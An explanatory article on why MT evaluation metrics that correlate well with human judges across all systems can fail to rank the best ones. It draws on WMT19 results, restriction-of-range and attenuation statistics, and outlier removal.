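# Why automatic metrics that agree with human judges overall can fail to rank the best systems

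## How automatic metrics are checked against human judges

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of machine output, most often translations, in place of a human judge. Researchers trust a metric to the extent that its scores agree with people's. To measure this agreement, they collect human scores for the output of several translation systems, score the same output with the metric, and calculate how closely the two sets of scores match. A system here is any translation or text-generation model being compared, such as a research prototype, an online service, or a general-purpose language model.

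Human judges are still the most reliable, but they are slow and expensive. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) timed professional translators judging English-to-Japanese output. The translators took 54 to 78 seconds per translated paragraph, depending on how many translations were on screen. At the faster pace, judging ten systems on a thousand paragraphs would take about 150 hours for one language pair, with one judgment per translation. A developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change to the training data helped can't wait that long. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that strong new models now come out every month, which is too fast for regular human studies. So developers use automatic metrics for nearly all everyday comparisons.

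### Three families of metric

The documentation of *wmt22-comet-da*, a metric from the translation company Unbabel, includes the German sentence "Dem Feuer konnte Einhalt geboten werden." The machine output is "The fire could be stopped". The reference, a human translation that the metric compares with the output, is "They were able to control the fire." Both are reasonable translations, but the only words they share are "the fire".

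That is a problem for BLEU, a metric from 2002 that measures word overlap. It calculates what share of the output's words also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, two of the five words here match ("the" and "fire"), as does one of the four pairs of words. No run of three matches, so the score is zero, which some software smooths into a small positive number. A wrong translation, "They were not able to control the fire", scores about 59 out of 100, because seven of its eight words match, along with five of seven pairs, three of six triples and two of five runs of four. Such chance effects of wording partly cancel out over a whole test set, which is what BLEU's inventors designed it to score.

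A similar metric, chrF, compares runs of up to six characters, so "stopped" gets partial credit against "stop". Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, ran both of these older metrics as baselines, and chrF outranked nearly all the newer metrics at scoring single passages.

Learned metrics replace the counting with a neural network trained on human ratings. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses a pretrained multilingual language model to turn the source, the output and the reference into three vectors. It then passes products of the vectors and absolute differences between them to a small network, which is trained to match human scores as closely as possible. Since the pretrained model tends to place phrases of similar meaning near each other, an output with "could be stopped" need not lose points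 against a reference with "were able to control". However, learned metrics depend on old ratings. The 2022 version of COMET learned largely from ratings of systems from 2017 to 2019, which were much weaker than today's.

Juraska and colleagues' MetricX-25 applies the same idea to a much larger model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its input also includes the language variety. In one of their examples, the British reference has "a draught from a grave" and the output has "a draft from a grave". BLEU would count the different spelling as a mismatch.

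A reference-free metric scores a translation without comparing it to a human one, a task also called quality estimation. Unbabel's *wmt22-cometkiwi-da* takes only the German sentence about the fire and the English output. Lavie and colleagues illustrate the task with the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the output "I don't speak Spanish!", to which they give an example score of 25%. The errors are clear from the source and output alone. Because such a metric can score text that no human has translated, developers can also run it inside a translation system to choose among candidate outputs.

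Some metrics now involve little more than prompting a large language model for a score. They belong to one of the last two families, depending on whether the prompt includes a reference.

### How people score translations

In Direct Assessment (DA), a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, made DA its official method in 2017. DA is quick and the raters need not be translators, but they give no reasons for their scores, and some are stricter than others. WMT therefore also publishes standardised scores, which express each rating relative to that rater's own average and spread. Ratings can also be sparse. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2020 English-to-German data had an average of 0.47 ratings per segment (a single sentence or passage) after quality control.

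Freitag and colleagues proposed that professional translators mark errors instead, under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The annotator highlights each error, assigns it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and grades its severity. A minor error adds 1 point and a major error adds 5, so a segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and lower is better. (Many papers put a minus sign in front, so higher is better.) A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a passage too garbled for anyone to list its errors adds 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 best combined a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart.

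MQM needs trained experts, and one segment can cost up to ten times as much as under DA. A text twice as long with the same density of errors also gets twice the penalty. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, combined MQM and DA to avoid both problems. In error span annotation (ESA), the annotator marks minor and major errors without categorizing them, then uses the marks as a guide to score the whole segment from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 70 to a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used a verb for putting something in. "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted" got 17 because the German translated "collards" as cabbages and "chard" as lard. WMT used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs in its 2025 evaluation of metrics. For the following year, WMT (2026) chose a contrastive version, cESA, in which annotators see three translations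 of the same text side by side.

Whatever the method, a system's human score is normally the plain average of its segment scores over the test set. System-level evaluation compares these averages, while segment-level evaluation compares single sentences or passages. Averaging is needed because individual scores are noisy. When Zouhar and colleagues showed annotators three translations at a time, the best two of ten systems averaged 83.2 and 82.6 and the weakest 64.5, but two annotators who scored the same translation differed by 17 points on average.

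### The WMT shared tasks

Much of the evidence on whether metrics agree with people comes from WMT, which runs two linked competitions called shared tasks. In the translation task, research teams translate the same unseen texts, the organisers add output from online services and language models, and people judge the translations. In the metrics task, other teams submit their metrics' scores for those translations, and the organisers measure how well each metric agrees with the human judgements. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues had about 20 translation systems per language pair.

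The translation task itself has also used metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, gave participants an early ranking based on metrics and warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to pick their outputs. WMT (2026) decided not to publish such a ranking again and planned to have people judge nearly every submission, though it kept the option of removing "obviously bad outlier systems" first. The next few paragraphs explain why one bad system can matter so much.

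### Four measures of agreement

Suppose that people and a metric have both scored six systems, five of them good and one very poor. The numbers are invented.

| System | Human score | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 76 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 83 | 74 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 82 | 78 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 81 | 75 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 80 | 77 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 40 | 40 | 6 | 6 |

Pearson correlation measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line. With $h_i$ and $m_i$ for the human and metric scores of system $i$, and bars for the averages, it is

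$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \; \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1. The averages here are 75 and 70. System F lies 35 points below the first and 30 below the second, so it contributes 1,050 to the top of the fraction, where the total is 1,257. The result is 0.99. That looks like a nearly perfect metric, and almost all of it comes from F. WMT (2019) announced this measure, with DA as the human score, for its system-level comparison of metrics.

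Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, which removes the size of the gaps. Without ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a system's two ranks and $n$ the number of systems. The squared differences in the table add up to 26, and $\rho$ is 0.26. F is still last on both lists, but it now counts as one place below E instead of 40 points below.

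Kendall correlation compares systems in pairs. Six systems make 15 pairs, and the metric puts 9 of them in the same order as people do and 6 in the opposite order. Kendall's $\tau$ is the difference divided by the total, (9 − 6)/15, or 0.20. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, 9 out of 15, or 60%. Without ties, each measure can be calculated from the other, and random ordering would give an average $\tau$ of 0 and an average accuracy of 50%. Five of the nine correct pairs compare F with a better system. Among the five good systems, the metric orders four of the ten pairs correctly.

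Pairwise accuracy is easy to interpret, but it can change only by whole pairs. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues compared ESA with an earlier MQM ranking of 13 sets of translations, which make 78 pairs, so each pair accounted for 1.28 percentage points. ESA agreed with MQM on 74 pairs, or 94.9%. The measure also penalizes swapping two near-equal systems as much as swapping the best and the worst. WMT used it from 2021 to 2023, then moved to soft pairwise accuracy, which takes statistical certainty into account. Under this measure, a metric loses little for putting two systems in the wrong order if neither its scores nor the human scores clearly separate them.

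At the segment level, the 2019 metrics task used a variant of Kendall's $\tau$ on pairs of translations of the same source text. According to Rei and colleagues, the organisers kept only pairs whose DA scores differed by more than 25 points, since smaller differences were too unreliable. This was a sensible way to deal with noise, but it excluded pairs that were close in quality.

### The systems that people actually compare

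Without F, the Pearson correlation falls from 0.99 to −0.30 and pairwise accuracy from 60% to 40%, even though the other five systems' scores are unchanged. Most people who use a metric aren't comparing against a system like F. They want to know whether their new model beats the previous one, or how it compares with the best systems in the field, and those systems are usually all fairly good and similar in quality.

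Real metrics have had the same problem. Rei and colleagues cite the 2019 task's finding that metrics at the time could not reliably rank the strongest systems. Ranking them may get harder as translation improves. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes WMT's 2024 test set as nearly solved for languages with plentiful training data. It argues that errors there are now so rare that differences in the scores of xCOMET, a learned metric, reflect the metric's bias toward certain words more than they reflect errors.

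Researchers validate a metric on all the systems they have, but developers use it mostly to compare the best ones. The metric may agree less with human judges on those systems, possibly because it fails to detect differences between good translations. But even a good metric could have a low or negative correlation with human scores when those scores are imperfect and the comparison covers five systems of similar quality.

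## What statistics predicts when the range of quality narrows

A metric's correlation with human judges depends on how much the systems differ in quality as well as on how accurately the metric scores them. Removing the weak systems shrinks the differences in quality but leaves the metric's errors the same size, so the correlation falls. Statisticians call this restriction of range and can predict the size of the fall with a simple model.

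### The same metric with a narrower spread

Suppose that a metric gives each system the score

$$m = a + bh + e$$

where $h$ is the system's human score and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The slope $b$ is the number of metric points a system gains for each extra human point. The error $e$ covers everything else that moves the metric, such as a reference that happens to use the same words as one system. Assume that $e$ averages zero, has nothing to do with $h$, and is typically as large for good systems as for bad ones.

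If $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the human scores (their typical distance from the average) and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors, the correlation in the full set is

$$r = \frac{b\sigma_h}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

Now keep only some of the systems, with human scores spread $u$ times as widely as before. A $u$ of 0.25 means a quarter of the original spread. Replacing $\sigma_h$ with $u\sigma_h$ and using the equation above to eliminate $b$ and $\sigma_e$ gives the correlation in the subset:

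$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The same model gives the chance that the metric puts two systems in the right order. If their human scores differ by $d$, their metric scores differ by $bd$ plus the difference between two errors, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_e$. With normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors, the chance is $\Phi\left(bd/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_e)\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a metric with a correlation of 0.97 in the full set, the results are:

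| Fraction of the full-set standard deviation | Correlation in a subset with that spread | Chance of ordering two systems that far apart correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 61% |

Halving the spread in quality once lowers the metric's agreement with human judges only slightly, because the differences in quality start out about four times as large as the errors. When the spread shrinks to a tenth of its original size, the errors are two and a half times as large as the differences.

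The ten English-to-Japanese systems described earlier spanned about 19 points out of 100, which would fit a standard deviation of about 6. A metric with a correlation of 0.97 would then have a typical error of 1.5 points on the human scale. The best two systems are only 0.6 points apart, a tenth of the standard deviation, so the metric would have a 61% chance of ordering them correctly.

### Pilots and students

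Karl Pearson derived the formula in 1903 in a paper on how natural selection changes the variability of organs. Psychologists later adopted it for tests that select people, and they usually use it in the opposite direction. For example, a university knows how its entrance test correlates with grades only among the students it admitted, and wants to estimate the correlation among everyone who applied. *Robustness Of Two Formulas To Correct Pearson Correlation For Restriction Of Range* (Tran, 2011) describes this use with the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for graduate school.

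During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent 1,036 men to pilot training regardless of their test scores (Thorndike, 1947, *Problems and Techniques*). A composite of the tests correlated 0.64 with success in training across the whole group, but only 0.18 among the 136 men who would have met the entry standards in force at the end of the war. Someone who saw only those 136 would have thought the tests nearly useless.

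The model predicts a large drop here too, though smaller than the one observed. Keeping the top 13% of a normal distribution leaves about 0.43 of the standard deviation, which would lower the correlation from 0.64 to roughly 0.34. The rest of the drop could be chance, since Thorndike warned that such a small group gives unstable results. The 136 had also passed a separate qualifying exam, which may have narrowed the group further.

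Thorndike notes that the general version of the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere, which are the assumptions about $b$ and $e$ above. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, cite research in which corrected correlations were closer to the truth than uncorrected ones even when the assumptions failed in various ways. However, *Have Standard Formulas Correcting Correlations for Range Restriction been Adequately Tested?* argues that even minor quirks in the shape of the distribution distort the corrections. For metrics, a straight line is a risky assumption because researchers want to know whether the relationship bends among the best systems, so the formula can only serve as a baseline.

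Psychologists have also disagreed about which correlation matters. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed. The exam was meant to choose among all the applicants. Carretta and Ree (2000), in *Pilot Selection Methods*, report that Damos preferred the uncorrected correlation because organisations never test a completely unscreened population. They reject this argument, citing Thorndike's pilots. But it fits machine translation quite well, since developers mostly compare systems that are already strong. The low correlation is the relevant one for that purpose, whatever its cause.

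### Errors in the human scores

So far we have treated $h$ as exact, but in practice it is an average of ratings that contain errors. These errors lower the correlation further, an effect known as attenuation. According to Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904.

Let $\sigma_\delta$ be the standard deviation of the error in a system's average human score. The reliability of the human scores, $\rho_h$, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between systems. In a subset with spread $u\sigma_h$,

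$$\rho_h = \frac{u^2\sigma_h^2}{u^2\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_\delta^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{observed}} = r'\sqrt{\rho_h}$$

The error $\sigma_\delta$ stays the same when the weak systems go, so the reliability falls.

The average gap of 17 points between two English-to-Japanese annotators implies an error of about 15 points in a single rating, if the annotators' errors are independent and normally distributed. An average over 625 passages would then have an error of about 0.6 points, and any biases the annotators share would add to this. In the full set, where the systems' quality has a standard deviation of 6 points, an error of 0.6 gives the human scores a reliability of 0.99 and lowers the correlation only from 0.97 to 0.965. Among systems whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the same error accounts for half the variance in the human scores and lowers the correlation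 from 0.37 to 0.26.

The human ranking also becomes uncertain. Such a human evaluation would correctly order two systems whose true scores differ by 0.6 points 76% of the time. The metric orders them correctly 61% of the time, so the two would agree in about 56% of cases. Even a metric with no error would agree with the human ranking only 76% of the time. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) mentions the extreme case in which no human difference in a group is statistically significant. Any correlation with a metric may then be pure chance.

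The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that more observations do not remove attenuation. Here the observations are systems, so adding more systems of the same kind would leave the expected correlation at 0.26. Collecting four times as many ratings per system would halve the error but raise the correlation only to 0.33, and even perfect ratings would raise it only to 0.37.

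Narrow range and unreliable measurement often occur together, and their combined effect can be large. Carretta and Ree describe their own earlier comparison of 16 tests for Air Force officers with five measures of success in pilot training. The average correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.13, depending on the measure of success. Correcting for restriction of range raised these averages to between 0.10 and 0.25, and also correcting for unreliability in the tests and the training measures raised them to between 0.25 and 0.58.

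### What four systems can show

The figures above are expected values. A correlation from a handful of systems can land almost anywhere around them.

Student (1908), in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, studied this with the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals. He divided them into groups of four, then paired the heights in one group with the finger lengths in the next, so that no real relationship remained. The 750 resulting correlations were spread almost evenly from −1 to 1. From this and a similar experiment with groups of eight, he guessed that when two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, the correlation in samples of size $n$ has a probability density proportional to

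$$(1 - r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$$

Fisher later derived the exact distribution in *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient in Samples*, confirming the guess. With four systems the exponent is zero, so a metric whose scores are unrelated to quality is equally likely to produce any correlation from −1 to 1. Its correlation would be above 0.9 in one comparison out of twenty and below −0.5 in one out of four.

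A real relationship can also disappear in samples this small. The heights and finger lengths had a correlation of 0.66 when correctly paired, but in 108 of the 745 samples of four that Fisher tabulated from Student's data, the correlation was zero or negative. The exact formula predicts about 84.

The expected correlation for the closely matched systems above was 0.26. If their scores are normally distributed, the same calculation gives a 34% chance of a negative correlation when four such systems are compared. The chance is 25% with eight systems and about 16% with sixteen. In each case $b$ is positive and the metric is as accurate as it was when its correlation was 0.97.

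WMT's published margins of error once left out much of this uncertainty. In the 2015 English-to-Czech comparison of 15 systems, BLEU had a correlation of 0.936 with human scores. Graham and Liu (2016) report in *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics* that WMT's method gave a 95% interval of about 0.931 to 0.940, while a standard method gave 0.813 to 0.979. WMT had recalculated the correlation many times with resampled human scores for the same 15 systems, so its interval covered the uncertainty in the ratings but not the chance that a different set of systems might have entered.

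Graham and Liu proposed a way to get more systems from existing data. They took two systems' translations of the same test set and randomly picked one of the two for each sentence, which produced a hybrid system. Repeating this with different pairs gave them 10,000 hybrids from 12 systems. The confidence intervals became far narrower, but the hybrids are not independent tests of a metric because they reuse the same translations. If a metric overrates one system, it will also overrate the hybrids that contain that system's sentences.

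### Persistent negative correlations

Narrowing the range can't make the *expected* correlation negative, although chance can make a single correlation negative. When systems are chosen by their human scores, the expected covariance between metric and human scores is $b$ times the variance of $h$, which is positive whenever $b$ is positive and the human scores differ. Independent errors in the ratings move the expected correlation toward zero but not past it. If correlations among the top systems were consistently negative across many separate comparisons, some part of the model would have to be wrong.

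One reason it could be wrong is the way the systems were chosen. Carretta and Ree point to a coordination test taken by Thorndike's pilots. Its correlation with success was 0.40 among all the men but −0.03 in the qualified group. The air forces had qualified the men on a composite score that included this test. Among men with similar totals, a high score on one test tends to go with lower scores on the others, which can cancel or reverse its relationship with success. With only 136 men in the qualified group, the true correlation could also be slightly positive and the −0.03 due to chance. Something similar could happen if research teams submitted only systems that either scored well on BLEU or impressed their own readers. Any system with a poor BLEU score would then be there because people liked it. Keeping only the top systems by human score wouldn't remove a bias already present in the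 full set.

The other possibility is that the metric really is worse at judging strong systems. In the model, this can happen in three ways:

- The slope $b$ shrinks. A metric trained on ratings of older, weaker systems might give good and excellent translations nearly the same score.
- The slope reverses. A metric might reward literal wording that people mark down once the obvious errors are gone.
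- The error $\sigma_e$ grows. If one strong system uses the metric to pick its outputs, for instance, its score may rise by more than its quality.

A correlation from a few systems is a poor way to detect a change in a metric's slope or error. In the subset with a tenth of the spread, either halving the slope or doubling the error would lower the correlation from 0.37 to 0.20. Researchers would need about 220 systems this close in quality to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level, even with perfect human scores. That is about eleven times as many as WMT had per language pair in 2025.

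### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations do make different predictions about what would happen with other data.

| Explanation | An equally narrow group of weak systems | More ratings per system | More systems of similar quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | Correlation just as low | Little change | Settles at a low positive value |
| Noisy human scores | Just as low, if the ratings are equally noisy | Correlation rises | Settles at a low positive value |
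| Too few systems | Just as erratic | Still erratic | Becomes stable |
| Metric worse at the top | Correlation higher than at the top | Stays low or negative | Settles at a very low or negative value |

The comparison with weak systems needs the least new data. Mathur and colleagues sorted systems by human score and calculated the correlation in a rolling window of four or eight systems, moving from the worst to the best one system at a time. This keeps the number of systems constant, whereas removing the worst systems one by one reduces both their number and their spread. The windows can still differ in spread. If the best systems are closer together than the worst, the model predicts a lower correlation at the top even for a metric that is equally accurate everywhere.

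Repeated ratings would show how much of a low correlation comes from noise. Researchers could split the ratings into two halves, estimate the reliability from how well the halves agree, and divide the observed correlation by the square root of that reliability. According to Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, this correction shows whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because two measures are really unrelated, but it doesn't make the measures any better. Researchers could also use one half of the ratings to pick the best systems and the other half as the scores for the correlation. If they used the same ratings for both, systems that were lucky in their ratings would be more likely to make the top group, and the same luck would then count as quality.

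A more direct test is to plot metric scores against human scores and compare the slope and scatter at the top with those further down. Selecting systems by their true quality lowers the correlation but leaves the slope unchanged, so a flatter line at the top would suggest a real fault in the metric. But noise in the human scores also flattens the line. If the human scores have a reliability of one half, the fitted slope is half the true one, and researchers would have to correct for this before concluding that the metric is at fault.

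Carretta and Ree describe a sequence of tests for comparing two groups of people, which would also work for comparing strong and weak systems. The first test is whether the errors are equally large in both groups. If they are, the next is whether one regression line fits both groups, and if it doesn't, whether the slopes or the intercepts differ. Different slopes would mean that the same gain in quality moves the metric less in one group than in the other. If only the intercepts differed, the metric would give one group higher scores than the other at the same quality, which would distort comparisons between strong and weak systems but not the ranking of the strong ones.

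## What happened when weak systems were removed from the 2019 data

The claim that metrics can fail to rank the best systems correctly comes mainly from the 2019 WMT metrics task. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) evaluated metrics on 233 translation systems in 18 language pairs. Thirteen research groups submitted 24 metrics, ten of them reference-free, and the organisers added 11 older ones, including BLEU and chrF. The human scores were standardised direct assessment (DA) ratings.

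The metrics looked excellent when all the systems in a language pair were included. The best metric had a Pearson correlation with human judgments above 0.95 in most pairs. Even BLEU, computed with the standard sacreBLEU implementation, was above 0.85 in 14 of the 18 pairs.

Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt, a machine translation researcher, suggested checking how much these figures depended on which systems took part. Ma and colleagues sorted the systems by human score, then repeatedly removed the worst ones and recalculated the correlation until only the best four were left. This is a top-N analysis, where N is the number of systems kept.

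### English to German

English to German had the most systems, 22. BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.969 across all of them, less than 0.5 across the best ten, and negative across the best six or four.

The starting figure is high largely because of one very bad entry, en_de_task. Raters gave it an average of 43 out of 100, while the next-worst system got 76 and the others between 80 and 93. It accounts for about 80% of the variance in the standardised human scores. In the slides for their conference talk, Ma and colleagues wrote that this outlier "makes the task for metrics too easy".

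We can use the published human scores to check how much of the fall in correlation the narrower range explains. The table applies the restriction-of-range formula to the starting correlation of 0.969. The reported figure for 20 systems comes from a reanalysis by Mathur and colleagues.

| Systems kept | Spread of human scores, as a fraction of the full set | Predicted correlation | Reported correlation |
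|---|---|---|---|
| Best 20 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Best 10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | Below 0.5 |
| Best 6 | 0.14 | 0.48 | Negative |
| Best 4 | 0.13 | 0.46 | Negative |

BLEU's correlation with human scores fell from 0.97 on all 22 systems to 0.81 on the best 20. The formula predicts almost exactly this drop for a metric that is equally accurate on weak and strong systems, so the drop is not evidence that BLEU is less accurate on the best ones.

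The correlations for the best ten, six and four systems are lower than predicted, which is weak evidence that BLEU really was worse at ranking the best systems. Under the same model, chance alone would produce a negative correlation about 11% of the time with these six systems and 19% of the time with these four, even if the human scores were exact. The three correlations also aren't independent, because each group contains the smaller ones.

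The human ranking is itself uncertain at the top. Facebook's system came first on standardised scores but third on raw averages, behind two systems from Microsoft. A correlation based on four systems can change a lot when the first and third swap places.

Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human assessment was sound, BLEU was no longer a reliable way to judge the best systems.

### The other language pairs

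The older metrics' correlation with human judgments clearly declined in seven of the 18 language pairs: German, Lithuanian, Russian and Chinese into English, English into German and Kazakh, and German into French. The slides describe a strong decline "across most language pairs", which is a broader claim than the paper makes. There was no strong decline for English into Czech, Gujarati and Russian or for Kazakh into English, and the correlations for English into Chinese rose as weaker systems were removed.

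The seven declines are not very surprising. In the earlier example of four closely matched systems, a metric that was equally accurate at every level of quality had a 34% chance of a negative correlation. At that rate, about six of 18 language pairs would show a negative correlation among their best four systems. This comparison is rough because the systems were closer together in some language pairs than in others.

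In most of the seven language pairs, agreement with human scores fell for nearly all the metrics. These declines are not independent evidence, because Ma and colleagues compared every metric with the same human scores for the same few systems. If raters happened to overrate one system, all the metrics would look worse.

Mathur and colleagues looked for a link with the quality of the systems. If metrics struggle with very good translations, the decline should be sharpest where the best systems are closest to human quality. That was the case in four language pairs:

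- German to English and English to German, where the correlation fell
- English to Russian, where it stayed about the same
- English to Chinese, where it rose

The correlation also fell for English to Kazakh, where raters gave the human translation 82 out of 100 and the best system 68. Having a system close to human quality was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the correlation to fall.

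Another possible explanation is the quality of the human translations. In both near-human pairs where the correlation fell, raters scored some systems above the human translation (three for English to German and ten for German to English). For English to Russian and English to Chinese, the human translation came first. A metric that rewards similarity to a reference could penalise a system for improving on it. The organisers' slides list references that are "possibly worse than MT" (machine translation) as a big challenge. However, four language pairs are too few to establish this explanation, and it can't account for English to Kazakh.

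### Metrics that seemed to hold up better

Ma and colleagues identified BERTr as the one exception to the decline among the reference-based metrics. For each word in the reference, BERTr finds the word in the output with the most similar vector in a pretrained language model, then averages these similarities. Its correlation fell less than the others' and stayed positive. The BERTr results cover only translation into English, which accounts for four of the seven language pairs.

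Some reference-free metrics improved as weak systems were removed. UNI and UNI+ improved for German to English and Russian to English, LP for German to English, and YiSi-2 for English to Kazakh. YiSi-2 compares the words of the source with those of the output, using vectors that cover both languages. Ma and colleagues suggested that UNI and UNI+ might be better at judging top systems, or systems of similar quality, than systems of widely varying quality.

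A metric's correlation can also rise because removing a weak system removes a large error the metric made about it. For English to Kazakh, Mathur and colleagues found that YiSi-2's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.69 when they removed the two worst of the 11 systems. Much of that increase may come from removing its errors on those two, in which case it is little evidence of how well YiSi-2 ranks the best systems.

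### Rolling windows

A top-N analysis leaves fewer systems at each step, so Mathur and colleagues also used the rolling windows described earlier, which have a fixed size of four or eight systems. If metrics are less reliable for strong systems, the correlation should fall as the window moves up from the worst systems to the best.

The correlation between metric scores and human scores varied widely across groups of four systems. For German to English, BLEU and chrF both had a correlation of about 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and about −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. ESIM, a neural metric trained on earlier direct assessment (DA) ratings by humans, showed the opposite pattern.

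The human scores of the first- and fourth-placed systems were only 0.025 apart on the standardised scale, where 1 is the typical spread of a single rater's scores. Each system had about 2,300 ratings, which gives its average a standard error of about 0.02, so the gap was barely larger than the standard error of one system's score.

For English to German, YiSi-2 correlated perfectly with human scores in some of the plots, but it had almost no correlation with them once Mathur and colleagues removed the two worst systems. They saw similar behaviour in all the language pairs. Correlations were more stable when more systems were included, but they showed no consistent trend with system quality.

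This is evidence against reading the top-N curves as a simple decline in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the metrics were equally good at every level. The windows overlap heavily. A language pair with 12 systems has nine windows of four, but at most three of them share no systems with each other.

The windows also differ in how spread out the human scores are. In English to German, the standard deviation of these scores is about 14 times as large among the worst four systems as among the best four, which alone should make the correlation much higher for the worst four. The systems ranked ninth to twelfth have less than a third of the spread of the top four, so a low correlation would not be surprising there either.

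Mathur and colleagues concluded that this method could not show whether metrics become less reliable as quality rises, because the typical 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few. The earlier calculation supports this conclusion, since detecting even a halving of a metric's slope among closely matched systems would take about 220 systems.

Averaging the correlations across 18 language pairs would give a more precise estimate. With four systems per pair, the average would have a standard error of about 0.14 if the pairs were independent. They aren't fully independent, because some teams entered several pairs, often with similar systems. A standard error of 0.14 would be enough to distinguish an average correlation of 0.4 from zero, but the average wouldn't show whether a low correlation came from the narrow range of quality among the top systems or from the metric being worse at judging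 them.

### How much the outliers mattered

Until 2014, WMT ranked metrics by Spearman correlation, which penalised them heavily for swapping systems with nearly equal scores. It then changed to Pearson correlation, which fixed that problem but gave a single very bad system much more influence on the correlation.

To measure that influence, Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 English-to-German systems at random. Whenever the sample included en_de_task, every metric they plotted had a correlation above 0.97. When it included neither of the two worst systems, the correlations depended much more on which systems they drew. In those samples, ESIM and YiSi-1 (a metric like YiSi-2 that compares the output with a reference) usually had much higher correlations than BLEU.

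The researchers then set a rule for finding outliers. For systems with human scores $s$, they calculated the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far a typical system lies from the middle one:

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\left(|s - \text{median}(s)|\right)$$

The factor 1.483 makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. Each system then gets a robust score

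$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

and the rule removes any system whose $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

For English to German, the median human score is 0.0875 and half the systems are within about 0.123 of it, so the MAD is 0.18. The worst system, en_de_task, has a $z$ of −10.2. The second worst, an anonymous online service called online-X, has a $z$ of −2.7, and the third worst has −1.2. The rule therefore removes the two worst systems.

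Using the mean and standard deviation would not have identified online-X as an outlier, because en_de_task inflates the standard deviation so much that online-X would be only 0.9 standard deviations below the mean. A single extreme score barely changes the median or the MAD.

The rule uses only human scores so that it doesn't remove evidence of a metric's mistakes. If people rate a system as average but a metric gives it a very low score, the system would look like an outlier on a plot of metric scores against human scores.

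Twelve of the 18 language pairs had at least one outlier, and the rule removed 18 systems in all. The table gives some of the correlations before and after their removal.

| Metric | English to German | English to Kazakh | Gujarati to English | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| chrF | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
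| ESIM | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 → −0.01 | 0.34 → 0.69 | −0.57 → 0.82 | −0.77 → 0.13 |

The original correlations for YiSi-2 were misleading. For English to German, its correlation of 0.92 with human ratings came entirely from the low scores it gave the worst systems. Its scores for the other 20 systems had no linear relationship with the human ratings. For English to Russian, its correlation was strongly negative because it gave a very high score to one very poor system. Without that system, there was almost no relationship.

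The outliers also made the metrics look more alike. With all the English-to-German systems included, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 0.97, close to ESIM's 0.99. Without the outliers, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81 and ESIM's to 0.93. Someone choosing a metric from the original results would have had little reason to switch from BLEU.

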